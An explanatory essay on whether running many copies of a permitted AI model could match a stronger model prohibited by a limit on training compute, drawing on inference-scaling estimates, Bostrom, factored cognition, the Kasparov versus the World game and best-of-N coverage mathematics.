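# Can many copies of a permitted AI model match a prohibited stronger model?

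## What does it mean for many copies of one AI model to match a stronger one?

AI developers can improve their systems by training a better model or by spending more computation on running one they already have, for instance by running many copies at once and combining their work. Most proposals for limiting AI address training. If a government or a treaty capped training but left existing models in use, anyone with enough chips could still put thousands of copies of a permitted model to work on one task. How much the cap limited AI capabilities would then depend on how far the combined copies fell short of the prohibited model.

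### Models, copies and teams

The AI models discussed here are files of numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, a neural network passes information through layers of connected nodes, and during training an algorithm adjusts the strength of each connection when the network makes mistakes. The weights are these connection strengths, and they stay fixed once training stops. Anyone who has the file can load it onto many sets of chips and run it on all of them at the same time, and each running instance is a copy.

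Copies of one model have identical weights, but they can differ in their context, their tools and the random choices made as they write. A copy's context is the text that a user has supplied and that the copy has produced so far, which serves as its working memory. One copy may have tools that another lacks, such as a terminal or a search engine. Even with the same context and tools, two copies will still tend to give different answers, because at each step the model computes probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, and the software normally draws one at random. A small difference in the draw might lead one copy to begin a proof by induction and another by contradiction, and from then on their contexts differ too. None of these differences adds to what training put into the weights, so a fact missing from the weights is missing from every copy, unless one of them can look it up.

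A model is also different from the product built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Engineers call the software that lets a model plan, use tools and keep notes "scaffolding". A copy that uses scaffolding to work in steps towards a goal is an agent, and several agents that work on one task and can exchange findings are a team. Teams can be large. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had put 10,000 agents on one famous problem in mathematics. Because a team is a system, people can rebuild it as often as they like without changing any model's weights.

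A person or a program also has to choose among the copies' answers. A verifier is anything that scores or checks an answer, such as a test suite for a computer program, a proof checker for a mathematical proof, or another model that grades an essay. Some verifiers are much more reliable than others. A proof checker hardly ever accepts an invalid proof of the statement it receives, whereas a model that grades essays can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them.

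### Training compute and inference compute

"Compute" means computation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications. A developer uses training compute to make a model, and anyone who runs the model uses inference compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a recurring one. A model's weights are what economists call "non-rival", meaning that a second user can have them without taking anything from the first. But every additional copy needs chips to run on, and those are rival.

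Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run "millions" of copies of it. The owner may prefer to run fewer copies and let each reason for longer. If each copy uses a hundred times as much computation, the chips can run a hundredth as many.

Within limits, inference compute can stand in for training compute. *GATE* expresses the exchange in one line:

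$$C_{T+\iota} = C_T \times \iota^{1/m}$$

Here $C_T$ is the training compute, $\iota$ is the factor by which the user multiplies inference, and $m$ sets the exchange rate between the two, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 1 to 2. The left-hand side is the training compute a model would need to perform as well without the extra inference. With $m = 2$, a hundredfold increase in inference makes a model trained on $10^{30}$ FLOP perform like one trained on $10^{31}$. Ord's rule of thumb, which falls within the same range, treats each tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more pre-training, so a model trained on $10^{24}$ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference might perform like one trained on about $10^{27}$. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both draw on the same 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David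 Atkinson, which predates the models that developers now train to reason at length.

Epoch AI and Ord also both describe limits to trading training for inference. According to Epoch AI, most single techniques can shift one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between the two, and combinations rarely exceed a few. If a task is too complex for the model, more inference does not help, and only a larger training run will. Ord describes similar plateaus, though he adds that developers were quickly finding ways to use more inference before they reached one. Neither formula distinguishes running many copies from running one copy for longer. Both treat inference as one quantity, whether one copy reasons for a week or a thousand copies reason for ten minutes each, but a thousand short attempts may not be worth the same as one long one.

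### A rule that limits training and permits running

Suppose a government or treaty forbids training any model with more than a set amount of compute, but lets people keep running existing models. Under this rule, a permitted model is a trained model that people may run, and a prohibited model is a stronger one that no one may train.

No international ban of this kind is in force as of October 2026. The closest text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. Under the treaty, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it, states would prohibit any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Thresholds in existing law, such as the one in the EU AI Act, also apply to training, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, but they determine which models are regulated and don't prohibit any. MIRI's draft would also require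 monitoring of large chip clusters and restrict some research. The hypothetical rule omits those provisions to isolate the effect of a limit on training.

The proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses postponing superintelligence for "potentially decades". During a ban that long, people would improve their scaffolding and, if nothing stopped them, buy more chips, so teams of copies would perform better in the tenth year than in the first, even if every copy still had the same weights.

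Nobody can test a team of permitted copies against a prohibited model that nobody has trained. Researchers have to compare existing models instead, by running a team of copies of a weaker model and seeing how close it comes to a stronger one. It is hard to know whether such a result carries over to a gap between models that nobody has measured.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The idea that many ordinary minds might add up to an extraordinary one predates today's language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that an intellect far beyond the human one could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence is made up of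 many smaller intellects whose combined performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

That last requirement is severe, because "any current cognitive system" includes companies, governments and whole scientific fields as well as single people. A team of permitted copies has to meet a much lower standard. It needs only to do what one particular stronger model would do, and that model may be far from superintelligent. Bostrom's terms are useful here mainly because they distinguish adding copies, which is the collective route, from better training, which is at least partly the quality route. A rule on training blocks the quality route.

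*Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, explains how adding more workers differs from making one worker faster. Someone has to break the task into parts that can be done in parallel, and the workers have to communicate, but none of them works any faster. In its example, a person searching the internet for one fact at ten times the normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. The case for expecting much from large groups rests on tasks that divide better than this one.

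The same chapter separates "direct reach" from "indirect reach". The three forms differ in direct reach because they are good at different tasks. Their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually bring about the others; a large enough collective could, for example, design a mind of higher quality. Under the hypothetical rule, a team of permitted copies might work out how to train a better model, but nobody could legally train it. If people obey the rule, the remaining question is about the team's direct reach and whatever it can gain by improving its own tools and methods.

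### Three standards of matching

"Match" can mean at least three things, and much disagreement about teams of copies comes from moving between them.

Under the equal-cost standard, a team of copies matches a stronger model if it reaches the same score on a set of tasks for the same running cost. The standard excludes training costs because, under the rule, the permitted model already exists and the prohibited one has no price. The standard is less strict than it sounds, because a weaker model usually costs less to run, so the budget for one run of the stronger model may pay for many copies.

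The any-cost standard removes the budget and requires only that some team, however large, reach the score. "Any cost" has to mean any cost that some real company or state could pay, because otherwise the standard would be too easy to meet. A program that types random characters, paired with a perfect proof checker, will eventually produce every proof that the stronger model could write.

Under the hardest-problems standard, the team matches the stronger model if it can solve the most difficult problems that model can solve, whatever the team's total score. These include, in particular, problems on which a single permitted copy almost always fails.

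An invented example shows how these come apart. Take 100 mathematical problems, 60 of them easy, 30 medium and 10 hard. The prohibited model costs 10 dollars per problem and solves all the easy ones, 15 of the medium and 5 of the hard, which makes 80. A permitted copy costs 1 dollar per problem. It always solves the easy ones, has a 5 per cent chance on each medium one, and never solves a hard one. Let *N* copies try each problem independently, and let a free and perfect verifier pick out a correct answer wherever there is one. The chance that at least one copy solves a given medium problem is then $1 - 0.95^N$, and the expected results are these:

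| Who works on each problem | Dollars per problem | Easy (of 60) | Medium (of 30) | Hard (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited model, one run | 10 | 60 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Permitted model, 1 copy | 1 | 60 | 1.5 | 0 | 61.5 |
| Permitted model, 10 copies | 10 | 60 | 12.0 | 0 | 72.0 |
| Permitted model, 22 copies | 22 | 60 | 20.3 | 0 | 80.3 |
| Permitted model, 40 copies | 40 | 60 | 26.1 | 0 | 86.1 |

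Ten copies cost as much as the prohibited model and score 72, so the group fails the equal-cost standard. With 22 copies the group matches the prohibited model's score, and with 40 it is six points ahead, so it passes the any-cost standard. It fails the hardest-problems standard in every row, so even 40 copies are not better than the prohibited model on the five hard problems, though a reader who saw only the last column would conclude that they were.

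If a permitted copy costs 25 cents instead of a dollar, 10 dollars pay for forty copies and the group also passes the equal-cost standard, but its results on the hard problems don't change. Whether a group meets the equal-cost standard can therefore depend on the price of chips, while a gap on the hardest problems can remain however far prices fall. A group might also solve all five hard problems but fail the equal-cost standard because each solution costs a million dollars. No user would pay that much for ordinary work, though a government might.

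The example assumes that a verifier can recognise right answers and that copies of the weaker model never solve hard problems. On a medium problem, an average of two copies in forty have the right answer, and without a verifier there is no reliable way to pick those two out from the other thirty-eight. The second assumption may be too strong, because a model that samples at random rarely has a chance of exactly zero. A hard problem may be one that a copy solves once in a billion attempts. An even chance of success would then take about 700 million attempts, or about $700 million at a dollar each, so whether the problem counts as out of reach depends on the budget.

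The standard a regulator should care about depends on the purpose of the rule. If the rule is meant to slow the general spread of AI through the economy, the equal-cost standard is close to the right test, because firms will not pay more for a team of copies than its work is worth. If the rule is meant to keep some dangerous ability out of the world, cost provides much less protection. Ord observes that a user can increase inference by a very large factor, 100,000 in his example, for a few important tasks and run everything else as before. An attacker who needs one working exploit can do the same, so the average score over a hundred tasks does not matter to him, and neither does the price if it is within his budget.

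## Why might a large group of equal minds do what no single one can?

People who expect a group of copies to do more than any single copy usually argue from human history. Companies of ordinary engineers routinely design and build airliners, which no engineer could do alone. Sceptics reply that some achievements have needed one exceptional mind, and that adding ordinary ones would not have replaced it.

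### The argument from civilisation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observes that the human population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. He suggests that this growth alone brings humanity close to a collective superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. Organisation has also improved. *SRG 4*, another summary from the reading group on his book, lists better communication, better incentives, less bureaucratic failure and ways of pooling information among the changes that make connected people more capable.

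Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that past jumps in intelligence came from new social units, not better individual brains. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system that was in practice more intelligent than he was, since he didn't understand its effect on the economy. They expect the next jump to come from AI agents that copy themselves, give the copies subtasks and recombine the results, with people taking part throughout. If they are right, a limit on training single large models restricts the wrong thing.

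Part of their evidence comes from experiments on single models. They and their colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length, and found that the written reasoning often resembled an argument among several voices. Strengthening this pattern improved accuracy. This is better evidence that argument helps than that using many copies helps. If one model can hold a whole debate in its own context, a stronger model can presumably hold a better one.

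The history is also less one-sided than they suggest. The primate hypothesis they cite, by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, links larger groups to larger brains, so individual minds were changing too. Bostrom himself points out that hunter-gatherer bands with little contact with wider civilisation still have intellectual skills that no other animal has. He concludes that much of human achievement depends on the individual brain.

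Bostrom also imagines a planet he calls MegaEarth, with a million times as many people as Earth. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 of them would be alive there. MegaEarth would have so many geniuses because people vary in ability, and a larger population contains more extreme cases. A million copies of one model all have the same ability, though chance will make some do better than others on a given problem. Copies therefore lack one of the main benefits of a large population, and have to rely on dividing the work and building on each other's results.

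The benefit of numbers is disputed even for people. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter objects that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's far larger number of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. By his own unpublished count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor. He blames limited attention, because researchers in a field can absorb only so many papers. Others reply that the easy discoveries have already been made. One of them, who worked on graphene, says each publishable experiment was much harder than the one before.

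The commenter's count fits both explanations, but which one is right matters for copies. If attention is the bottleneck, agents that read quickly and search each other's notes might ease it. If the problems are getting harder, a larger group of copies will meet the same difficulty as a larger group of people.

### What copies have that people lack

An AI developer with spare chips can load another copy of a model in minutes, while a company that wants another experienced engineer has to find one or spend years training one. *Superintelligence 5* lists further advantages that Bostrom expects digital minds to have: people can edit them easily, duplication can give them the same goals, and some kinds could share memories. According to *SRG 4*, people can't share memories directly because each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no common format for moving a thought from one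 head to another. Copies of one model have a common format because their weights are identical.

Copies of the same model may not share a goal. One told to finish quickly may work against another told to check everything. Still, unlike human employees, copies don't compete for promotion or leave for another employer.

These advantages make cooperation easier, and cooperation matters a lot in human groups. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* summarises a 2010 study in which Anita Woolley and colleagues tested groups on visual puzzles, brainstorming, negotiation and checkers. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the members' ability to coordinate explained this better than their average or highest intelligence. That finding comes from comparing groups with one another, so it doesn't show whether a well-coordinated group can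 beat one person who is much more able than any of its members.

### The "country of geniuses"

The best-known picture of many copies at work is Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined millions of instances of one model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He used the phrase again in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which argues that such systems might arrive within one to two years and could pose the most serious national security threat in a century (Fortune, 2026).

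The members of this country are already exceptional individually, so the image supports the collective route less than it seems to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains the phrase as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in a 2026 essay on large groups of agents, calls the intelligence of each mind "a crucial part of the premise". He notes a similar premise in Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's paper on AI that automates AI research, which describes the equivalent of "millions of top-notch human researchers". We can't infer from either description what millions of mediocre minds could do.

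How much this weakens the argument depends on when a ban begins. If the best permitted model is already as good as Amodei describes, the ban has come too late, and running a country of geniuses is legal. If it is much weaker, his description does not apply, and a different argument is needed to show that organisation can make up the difference.

### Factored cognition and HCH

The most systematic attempt at such an argument is factored cognition, the idea of breaking a hard problem into small pieces and giving each to a worker who sees little else. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised version called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". He imagined a person answering a question with the help of a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if he also had the machine. Each question can lead to further questions, so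 the person is in effect consulting a tree of copies of himself. Christiano wanted to define what someone would conclude after far more thought than one person has time for, as a possible target for training AI.

Suppose a client asks whether a new 300-page contract is riskier for the buyer than last year's version, and each copy can read only twenty pages. The top copy cannot read either contract in full, so it divides both versions into thirty ten-page sections and asks a new copy to compare each pair, reporting what changed and whether it hurts the buyer. A copy that meets a difficult clause asks further copies how a court would read it. The copies keep dividing questions until each is small enough to answer directly. Each copy then combines the answers it receives and passes the result up, and the top copy writes its conclusion from thirty half-page reports.

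Now suppose that page 4 of the new contract changes the definition of "delivery", and page 290 sets a penalty for late delivery. The copy that reads page 4 sees a harmless definition, and the copy that reads page 290 sees the same penalty as last year, so neither reports a problem. A lawyer who had read both pages might notice the new risk, but the team will miss it unless some copy thinks to ask which definitions changed and where else those words appear.

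Factored cognition assumes that every hard thinking task can be split into small ones, each of which a limited mind can complete without seeing the rest. In one sense this is trivially true, since enough people with pencils could run any computer program, including a language model, by carrying out its tiny steps by hand. Copies of the permitted model could compute the prohibited model's answers this way if they had its weights, but those don't exist because nobody has trained it. The permitted model therefore has to work out for itself how to split up the task, and that may be the hard part.

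Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised a related objection in 2018 in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He doubted that a large organisation of people who each think for a short time could match one very able person who thinks for a long time. They might manage it by following a procedure that none of them understood, but then the intelligence would be in the procedure, which somebody would have to supply.

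In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research nonprofit Ought tested factored cognition with human participants. Its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants could sometimes expose a false claim this way, because its argument contained an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and the researchers called the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps. They expected larger argument trees and better guidelines to improve it. The task was much easier than inventing an argument, since the researchers had already broken each one into steps.

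Errors in single steps matter more as a tree of copies grows. If each copy above the bottom level puts questions to ten others, a tree with three levels contains 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 copies, and one with four levels contains 1,111. Suppose each copy is right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and one wrong answer anywhere spoils the result. The chance of a correct final answer is $0.99^{111}$, or about one in three, for the smaller tree and about one in 70,000 for the larger. Real teams can do better by asking several copies the same question and checking the answers, but those checks help only if someone can recognise a bad answer.

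### Problems that have to fit in one head

Bostrom accepts that a better mind may do things that no number of lesser ones can. In his view, a quality superintelligence might solve some problems that a loosely connected collective could not solve without first making itself more intelligent. The parts of these problems depend on one another in complicated ways, and nobody can verify the steps independently. The problems may also require concepts too deep or complicated for existing minds to discover or use. He suggests that some scientific breakthroughs, works of art and kinds of strategy involve problems like these.

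*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a single fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, since it can do the parts one after another without having to coordinate with other minds. A group may contain more varied approaches, but one mind could also try different approaches at different times. If this is right, a thousand copies of a permitted model can do no more than one copy with good notes and a thousand times as long. That copy would probably finish a long calculation or a search through many cases eventually, but neither more time nor more copies will solve a problem that needs an idea the model cannot form.

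It is hard to say in advance which problems are of this kind, because new concepts change how much a mind has to hold at once. Students now use calculus to solve in minutes problems that took great ingenuity before anyone had invented it. A team of copies could likewise build up notation, software and partial results until a hard problem became a series of manageable ones. But Newton and Leibniz had to invent calculus before ordinary students could use it, and Bostrom and Christiano leave open whether many weaker minds would have invented it by small steps.

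### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played an internet game against the World Team, which anyone could join by voting on its moves. Microsoft (1999), the organiser, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Kasparov moved every 48 hours, and the team had a day to vote on its reply. Four young players officially coached it. The game lasted four months and ended at move 62, when 51 per cent of the voters chose to resign.

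Kasparov's game against the World was very close by all accounts. Kasparov said that he had spent more energy on it than on any other game, and that he often couldn't tell who was winning. More than 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and on one move 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves, so the average voter was clearly a much weaker player than Kasparov. Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* treats the game as strong evidence that large groups can solve creative problems far beyond the reach of any member.

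An earlier World Team had lost easily to the former champion Anatoly Karpov, so numbers alone don't explain the result. Nielsen gives most of the credit to better coordination, and especially to Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old coach. She read the public forum, corresponded with strong players and kept a tree of possible moves with the best arguments for and against each. The tree stopped people from re-examining moves that others had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World Team played her recommendation every time. In a team of AI agents, an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work and collects the results) would do a job similar to Krush's, and shared memory would take the place of her tree.

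Krush's own account, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), shows where the ideas came from. She describes finding the surprising queen move on move 10 while studying positions on a pocket set. The idea behind move 18 came from Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, while the game was going on. For move 26, she and her helpers were concentrating on a bishop move until a forum member who called himself "Yasha" suggested a pawn advance, which a grandmaster analysed overnight before she recommended it. Kasparov suspected that her name concealed an army of grandmasters, but she replied that it was closer to a pseudonym for the forum.

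A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay doubted that the crowd had contributed much. He estimated that Kasparov was rated 300 to 400 points above Krush and only about 150 above Khalifman. Under the standard rating formula, a player 150 points weaker can expect about 30 per cent of the points, so Khalifman, the World Team's best adviser, was not far below Kasparov. A day for each move also reduced Kasparov's advantage in rapid calculation, because everyone could look up openings and move the pieces on a real board. The commenter would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters analysing together against Kasparov at this pace. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions through Krush. He also pointed out that Kasparov had his own human advisers and chess programs, and could read much of the World Team's discussion.

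The coordination was fragile too. At move 51 the voters rejected Krush's recommendation for the first time in three months, amid suspicions of vote-stuffing, and Kasparov later said that the game swung decisively in his favour after that move. Regan recounts in *Proving the Win After 58...Qf5* that at move 58 Microsoft's site never posted Krush's analysis, and the voters chose a move that analysts already knew would lose. Her alternative would have prolonged the game, though later computer analysis found that it also lost.

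The match is good evidence that a well-organised group can play far above the level of its typical member. It is weaker evidence that a group can exceed its best member, since this one included a player of Khalifman's strength and lost. It is also an imperfect model for copies, because the World Team's players differed widely. Fifty thousand copies of Krush would probably have found her move on move 10, but they might also all have spent move 26 analysing the same bishop move.

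### Why diversity helps copies less

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make a philosophical case for groups of AI systems in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, and their case depends on differences of this kind. They expect a diverse group to consider more hypotheses than one expert would and to keep unpopular ideas alive for longer. With stomach ulcers, for example, most researchers blamed excess acid for decades, while a few continued to suspect bacteria and were eventually proved right. In a diverse group, cautious members can also guard against error while bolder ones pursue unlikely ideas, which is difficult for one mind to do.

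The mathematical argument for large groups relies on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 about problem-solvers who each improve a solution until they get stuck. The theorem assumes that wherever one of them gets stuck short of the best solution, someone else in the pool can make progress. Under this and a few other conditions, a large enough team drawn at random will beat a team of the best individual performers. In the proof, the pool is so large that the team of best performers consists entirely of copies of the best problem-solver, which all get stuck in the same place. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the result is trivial because it follows almost directly from the assumptions. Whether or not she is right, the theorem does not support using a team of identical members.

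Singer and Garzino Demo count both random sampling and different instructions as real sources of diversity among copies of a language model. Raising the randomness may let one copy avoid a mistake that another makes, and a copy told to reason as an economist will notice different things from one told to reason as a political theorist. They write that different perspectives can bring the benefits of diversity without a second underlying model. But they also warn that a critic made from the same model is limited by the same training, so if the model doesn't know about some chemical interaction, the critic generally won't either.

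The two statements can both be true if different instructions mainly help copies use knowledge the model already has. A copy told to look for security flaws may find one that the others overlooked, even though all of them could have recognised it. Instructions do not add knowledge that is missing from the weights. How often copies make the same mistakes has to be measured.

The deepest kind of diversity on Singer and Garzino Demo's list comes from models with different training data or different architectures. A limit on training would not necessarily remove it, because several companies' existing models could remain in use and one team could combine them. Their argument supports that kind of team more strongly than it supports any number of copies of a single model.

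## How far does running many independent attempts and keeping the best one go?

The simplest way to use many copies is to have each one attempt the whole task independently, then keep the best result. Engineers call this best-of-N, where N is the number of attempts. It avoids the difficulties of factored cognition because nobody has to split the task into parts, and the mathematics is simple enough to estimate how far the method can go. But it needs a verifier that can recognise the best attempt.

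### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With *p* at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is just under 10 per cent in ten attempts, 63 per cent in 100, and almost 100 per cent in 1,000. An even chance takes about 0.7/*p* attempts, and a 95 per cent chance takes about 3/*p*. If *p* is zero, the chance stays at zero however many attempts are made.

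Copies with identical weights still count as independent here because each makes its own random draws, so one copy's failure on a given problem doesn't make the next copy more likely to fail. But every copy has the same chance *p* of solving the problem, and *p* is low if training left the model weak at that kind of problem.

Averaging this chance over a set of problems gives the expected coverage, the share of problems that at least one of *N* attempts solves. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, using models that are now several generations old. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the issues with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43 per cent. Five attempts solved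 more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost less than a third as much, so the weaker model met the equal-cost standard on this benchmark. However, these figures count an issue as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's tests, and a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests.

In the same experiments, *p* appeared to be zero or close to it for eight small models from the Pythia family, which failed every problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Another small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02 per cent of the problems with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. With 100 attempts it could have solved 2 per cent at most, so a test that short would have missed most of the problems it solved with 10,000. Even 10,000 failures on a problem show only that *p* is probably below about 0.03 per cent.

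### Why coverage rises slowly across a mixed set

If *p* were 1 per cent for every problem in a set, coverage would rise from 63 per cent after a hundred attempts to almost 100 per cent after a thousand, but real sets mix easy and hard problems. In a set of 100 problems, *p* might be 30 per cent for thirty of them, 1 per cent for another thirty, 0.01 per cent for thirty more, and zero for the last ten. One attempt at each would solve about 9 problems on average, ten attempts 32, a hundred 49, a thousand 63 and ten thousand 79. Beyond the first ten attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 15 problems, because it finishes one group and only begins on the next.

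Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the chance of failing a given problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, *N*. Across a whole set of problems, however, the unsolved share often falls only as a power law. Once most problems are solved, it is roughly proportional to $N^{-b}$, where *b* depends on the model and the problems. The researchers proved that this happens when the set has enough problems with a tiny chance *p* of being solved in one attempt, specifically when the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. Ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved if *b* = 1, but half as many if *b* = 0.3.

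An evaluator can also use this result to forecast what a large group of copies could do, by estimating *p* for each problem from a modest number of attempts, fitting a curve to the distribution, and calculating coverage for a much larger *N*. On artificial data, this needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation than extending the coverage curve directly. The forecast still depends on guessing correctly how many problems have a *p* too small to observe.

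A weaker model can gain more from repeated attempts than a stronger one if its results vary more. *CWE-bench* (2026) reports an example from 250 tasks in which agents repair security flaws in software. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, succeeded on all four attempts at 138 tasks and on only some attempts at another 44, so extra attempts added little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, succeeded on only some attempts at 92 tasks. Its success rate per attempt was 6.6 points lower than Astra's, but after four attempts the two models were practically level, with Flash ahead by two tasks (73.6 per cent solved to Astra's 72.8).

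### Closing a gap in scores

Many tasks have a graded result, such as the speed of a program or the stiffness of a design. Suppose one copy's scores on a task follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of *N* attempts is then

$$\mu + \sigma a_N \approx \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give exact values of $a_N$: 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. Doubling a group from 100 copies to 200 thus raises its expected best by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

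The square-root formula shows how slowly the best score grows, but it is too optimistic for counting copies. It gives 3.03 for 100 draws, where the true value is 2.51. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a better one, $a_N \approx (0.2069\ln\ln N + 0.942)^4$, for samples of up to 100 million. If a stronger model typically scores some number of standard deviations above the weaker model's mean, we can set $a_N$ equal to that number and solve for *N*. The results, rounded, are:

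| Gap to close | Copies by the square-root formula | Copies by the accurate formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 90 | 450 |
| 4 standard deviations | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 standard deviations | 270,000 | 2 million |

Getting a score four standard deviations above the weaker model's average takes about forty times as many copies as getting one three above it, and five takes about a hundred times as many as four. Because the gap is measured in standard deviations of the weaker model's scores, that model's consistency matters as much as its average. Suppose the stronger model scores 75 and the permitted model averages 60. If the permitted model's standard deviation is 5 points, the gap is three standard deviations and closing it takes 450 copies. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the gap is five standard deviations and closing it takes 2 million copies.

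Toby Ord stressed in an interview with 80,000 Hours that inference is a recurring cost, so the user has to run those copies again for every new task. The exception is a result that people can reuse, such as a proof, a faster program or a working exploit, because the copies only have to find it once.

### How soon the best score flattens

Wang and colleagues have the most direct measurements for agents on long tasks. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, about 100 times on each of 12 tasks, ranging from GPU programs to formal proofs. Each agent worked alone, for 12 hours on all but one task, and a scorer graded what it submitted. Twenty agents achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the improvement from about 100 agents, and fifty achieved 81 to 100 per cent.

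The table below shows five of the tasks. The last column gives the score that the normal distribution predicts for the best of 100, calculated from the agents' mean and standard deviation.

| Task | One agent, average | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 100 | Predicted best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes in a graph (points out of 100) | 52.1 | 69.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid (points out of 100) | 62.0 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 106.9 |
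| Filling gaps in a formal proof (points out of 100) | 3.5 | 12.2 | 17.7 | 19.0 | 14.8 |
| GPU program for an attention layer (calls per millisecond) | 7.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 15.5 |
| GPU program for a vision network (speed-up) | 3.6 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 7.3 |

The prediction is almost exact for the first task and poor for most of the others. For the advertisements, it exceeds the maximum possible score because some runs failed badly, which increased the standard deviation without making high scores more likely. On the attention-layer program, scores clustered just below 12. On the formal proof, however, the best run scored well above the prediction. Since normal curves fit badly even at 100 copies, the figures of 20,000 and 2 million show how steeply the required number of copies rises but can't be used to forecast the number for a particular task.

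The early flattening is about what we would expect if scores are normally distributed. In that case, 20 copies should give 74 per cent of the gain from 100, and 50 copies should give 90 per cent. The gain would keep growing slowly after that, and 10,000 copies would give about one and a half times the gain from 100. The experiment ended at about 100 runs per task, so it doesn't show whether real agents would keep improving like this.

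For current agents, giving one copy more time works even less well than running more copies. On the graph task, the average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve, whereas the better of two independent six-hour runs averaged 57.6 for the same number of agent-hours. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance also plateaued, and sometimes declined, when agents could take more turns. One cause was that the growing record of earlier work interfered with an agent's reasoning, making it lose correct answers it had already reached.

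### Wrong answers that pass the test

The discussion so far assumes a perfect verifier, which is rare outside formal mathematics. Suppose a weak model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, and the test suite wrongly accepts 2 per cent of its incorrect answers. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are correct and pass, and about 198 are incorrect and also pass. An answer that passes is therefore right only about a third of the time. Running a million attempts increases both numbers in the same proportion, so the odds stay the same. A stronger model that is right half the time on its first attempt does better, even without a test.

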